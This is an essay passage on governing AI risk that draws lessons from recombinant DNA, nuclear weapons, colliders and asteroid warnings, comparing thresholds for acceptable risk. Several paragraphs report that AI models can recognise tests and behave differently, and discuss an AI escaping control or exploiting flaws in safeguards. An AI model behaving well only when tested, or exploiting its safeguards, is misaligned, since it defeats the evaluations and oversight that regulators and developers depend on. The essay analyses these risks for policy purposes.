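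The result in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* leaves more room for containment than the title suggests. A checker does not have to be right about every program if it blocks whatever it cannot clear, though it would then block a lot of useful work. People also run billions of programs on their phones without any proof of safety, and no disaster has followed. The paper makes this last point too, but questions whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligent system.

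As a second barrier, biologists weakened the organism. Developers can similarly try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. As with the weakened bacterium chi-1776, the resulting model may be less useful, and someone else can build a version without the weakness.

### Starting strict and relaxing on evidence

American officials could relax the rules on recombinant DNA because tests on the laboratory strain K-12 showed how it would behave elsewhere. AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some then behave differently, so tests may not show how a model will behave in use.

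Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, and a test that would expose an unsafe model nine times out of ten. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%. Now suppose an unsafe model would recognise the test 95% of the time and behave well. It would then fail only

0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%

of the time, and a pass would lower the chance that it is unsafe only from 10% to 9.6%. A regulator who relaxed the rules after that result would have learned almost nothing.

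Evidence about mechanisms would be more useful. The strongest reason to trust E. coli K-12 was that biologists knew which abilities it lacked. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, and Narayanan and Kapoor count this as one of the defenders' advantages. But researchers cannot yet reliably determine a model's intentions this way.

E. coli K-12 also changed little for decades, so evidence about it stayed useful. AI developers replace their models every few months, and each new model may need new evidence. Unlike the biologists, they mostly start with lighter safeguards and add stronger ones when a model reaches a threshold. If they add them too late, the harm may already have happened, whereas relaxing safeguards too slowly wastes time and money.

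### How much risk people have been willing to accept

AI Impacts compared the extinction risks that scientists have called acceptable with the risks that AI researchers expect. The table adds Huw Price's ceiling and applies every figure to today's population of 8 billion.

| Whose figure | Probability | What it is | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | 10⁻¹⁵ a year | Limit derived from British rules on nuclear waste | One in 125,000 years |
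| Dar and colleagues | 2 in 100 million | Upper bound for ten years of the Brookhaven collider, which they called safe | 160 |
| Price | 1 in 10 million | Very crude ceiling for AI | 800 |
| Compton | 3 in a million | Limit for the atomic bomb, as Pearl Buck reported it | 24,000 |
| Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist | Perhaps as high as 2% | Limit for AI, if it answered humanity's greatest questions | 160 million |
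| Median AI researcher in a survey | 5–10% | Estimate of a catastrophe such as extinction | 400–800 million |

The researchers' median is at least 16,000 times Compton's limit. In the survey, the researchers estimated the risk they expected, not the risk they would allow, and most of them do not decide what companies build, so the median does not show that they have accepted a risk Compton would have refused. The two figures also cover different periods, and Compton's comes from a single magazine article of doubtful reliability.

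Someone who believes the survey figure and accepts Compton's limit needs a further argument for going ahead, such as enormous benefits or the certainty that a worse developer will go ahead anyway. Compton feared a Nazi victory, so his limit already allowed for an argument of that kind. Sceptics who accept the limit would also have to show that the true risk is well below Yann LeCun's ceiling of 0.01%, which is 33 times Compton's limit.

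*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls the probability that powerful AI escapes human control the "Compton constant". PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate it, and that he put it at 90%. But the surviving atomic bomb calculation gives a ratio of energies, not a probability. It used the worst value for each unknown quantity. For AI, the worst value of most unknowns leads to disaster, so the same method would forbid almost everything.

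Kent wanted limits on acceptable risk agreed well before any risky experiment, in debates that included experts with no stake in it. This method carries over to AI better than the others, because people can agree on a limit without knowing the risk, but they still need a way to tell whether a project meets it. Kent considered the objection that such strict limits would halt progress, and replied that nobody had yet shown this with specific examples.

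AI companies have mostly set their own limits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces these to commitments that 16 developers signed at a summit in Seoul, and contrasts them with outside campaigns for "red lines" that no developer may cross. Aircraft engineers, by comparison, work to a limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that new AI safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led AI developers away from asking how much risk the public would accept, a question nuclear engineers had to answer.

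*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common limits based on expected harm. For misuse, analysts would list likely scenarios, estimate the harm expected without AI, and work out how much harm a model of a given ability would add. This method resembles the event trees that reactor engineers use. It is most promising for crimes such as hacking, which have a record to start from, and least promising for loss of control, which has never happened.

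### Lessons that other people have drawn

Besides the bomb, recombinant DNA, colliders and AI, AI Impacts studied the dispute over sending radio messages to possible alien civilisations. Some scientists feared the messages would attract hostile attention, and asked for a halt and a conference. Conferences took place, but the field never agreed on rules, and someone sent another message as recently as 2017. AI Impacts found that scientists often ask for a moratorium when a risk is very uncertain, and that they prefer to keep the discussion among themselves, but only the biologists working on recombinant DNA got their moratorium. In 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, and no pause followed.

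In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found no perfect match. If dangerous AI needs costly equipment that inspectors can find, an international system like the one for nuclear technology might work. If it is cheap, the history of genetic engineering is a better guide. Vermeer was wary of copying encryption policy, because American export controls left weak encryption in use for decades and made industry lose trust in the government. He also thought that accounts of AI catastrophe were less detailed than those of nuclear war.

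Physical things are easier to control than knowledge, so many proposals would control advanced chips much as nuclear treaties control uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and notes the limits of this idea. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, apparently because it would have preserved America's lead, and a similar plan for AI could fail for the same reason.

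*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, by Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser in Issues in Science and Technology, focuses on who makes decisions about new technologies. When physicists held back papers on fission around 1940, their Soviet colleagues took the silence as confirmation that a bomb was possible. A residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had more success. It added laboratory inspections to the federal rules on recombinant DNA, and the city became a centre of biotechnology. American courts largely excluded the polygraph, an unreliable lie detector, but by 1983 employers and others outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing by experts is not enough, and that people outside the field should review a technology repeatedly as its uses change.

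In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) object to using the 1975 Asilomar conference as a model for AI. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only meeting at the same site, which produced 23 principles for AI. Blue and Hogan argue that the meeting let the people building the technology set the terms of the debate. Participants at a meeting 25 years after the original conference, including many of the 1975 organisers, had already judged the model out of date, partly because so much money by then depended on the science. The objection about money is stronger for AI, where the largest developers are among the world's most valuable companies.

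Analogies to past technologies can mislead. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons may make it seem easier to control than it is, and comparing it to the internet may make it seem safer than it is, since the internet's designers foresaw few of its dangers. History can't be rerun, so nobody knows which outcomes were due to good policy.

### Resilience or stricter precaution

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true level may be zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more observations resolved the question. Lunar germs and dangerous strangelets were also speculative by this definition. Narayanan and Kapoor say the same of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against its makers' intentions. They want societies to build resilience, the capacity to absorb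 harm and recover from it, instead of restricting AI in advance.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the hard-to-make material on which nuclear controls depend, and that rivals can catch up within months. Governments would therefore have to keep tightening restrictions on AI that also burden people who have done nothing wrong. They could instead help hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws, or screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. The replacement of encryption to protect against quantum computers supports this view, because it also turned out to be useful against discoveries by AI.

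Resilience is much weaker against a harm that leaves nobody to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that governments have done too little to build it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to creating a category of speculative risk and then giving it low priority. The asteroid supports that objection, since astronomers responded to a 2% risk of impact by studying it urgently. But they had seven years before the possible impact and telescopes that could determine whether it would hit. AI researchers have no equivalent of those telescopes.

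Price favours stricter precaution, with the heavier burden of proof on those who would dismiss the threat. One objection is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. Price answers that the engineers who warned about Challenger also had no large trials to rely on, and that decisions often have to rest on rough expert judgement. Price grants that people could abuse this reasoning by inventing disasters, but says the problem does not arise for AI, because leading scientists put the risk far above the tiny probabilities that make such reasoning absurd. A capable AI system might also exploit mistakes in the safeguards against it, which is a reason for strictness that did not apply in any of the earlier cases.

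The two sides disagree less about what to do now than their arguments suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most resilience measures, including early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, to help however AI develops. The dispute is mainly over measures such as releasing powerful models openly. Open release would help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Developers have good reason to delay releasing their most capable models, because they can still release them later but cannot take back copies that others have made.
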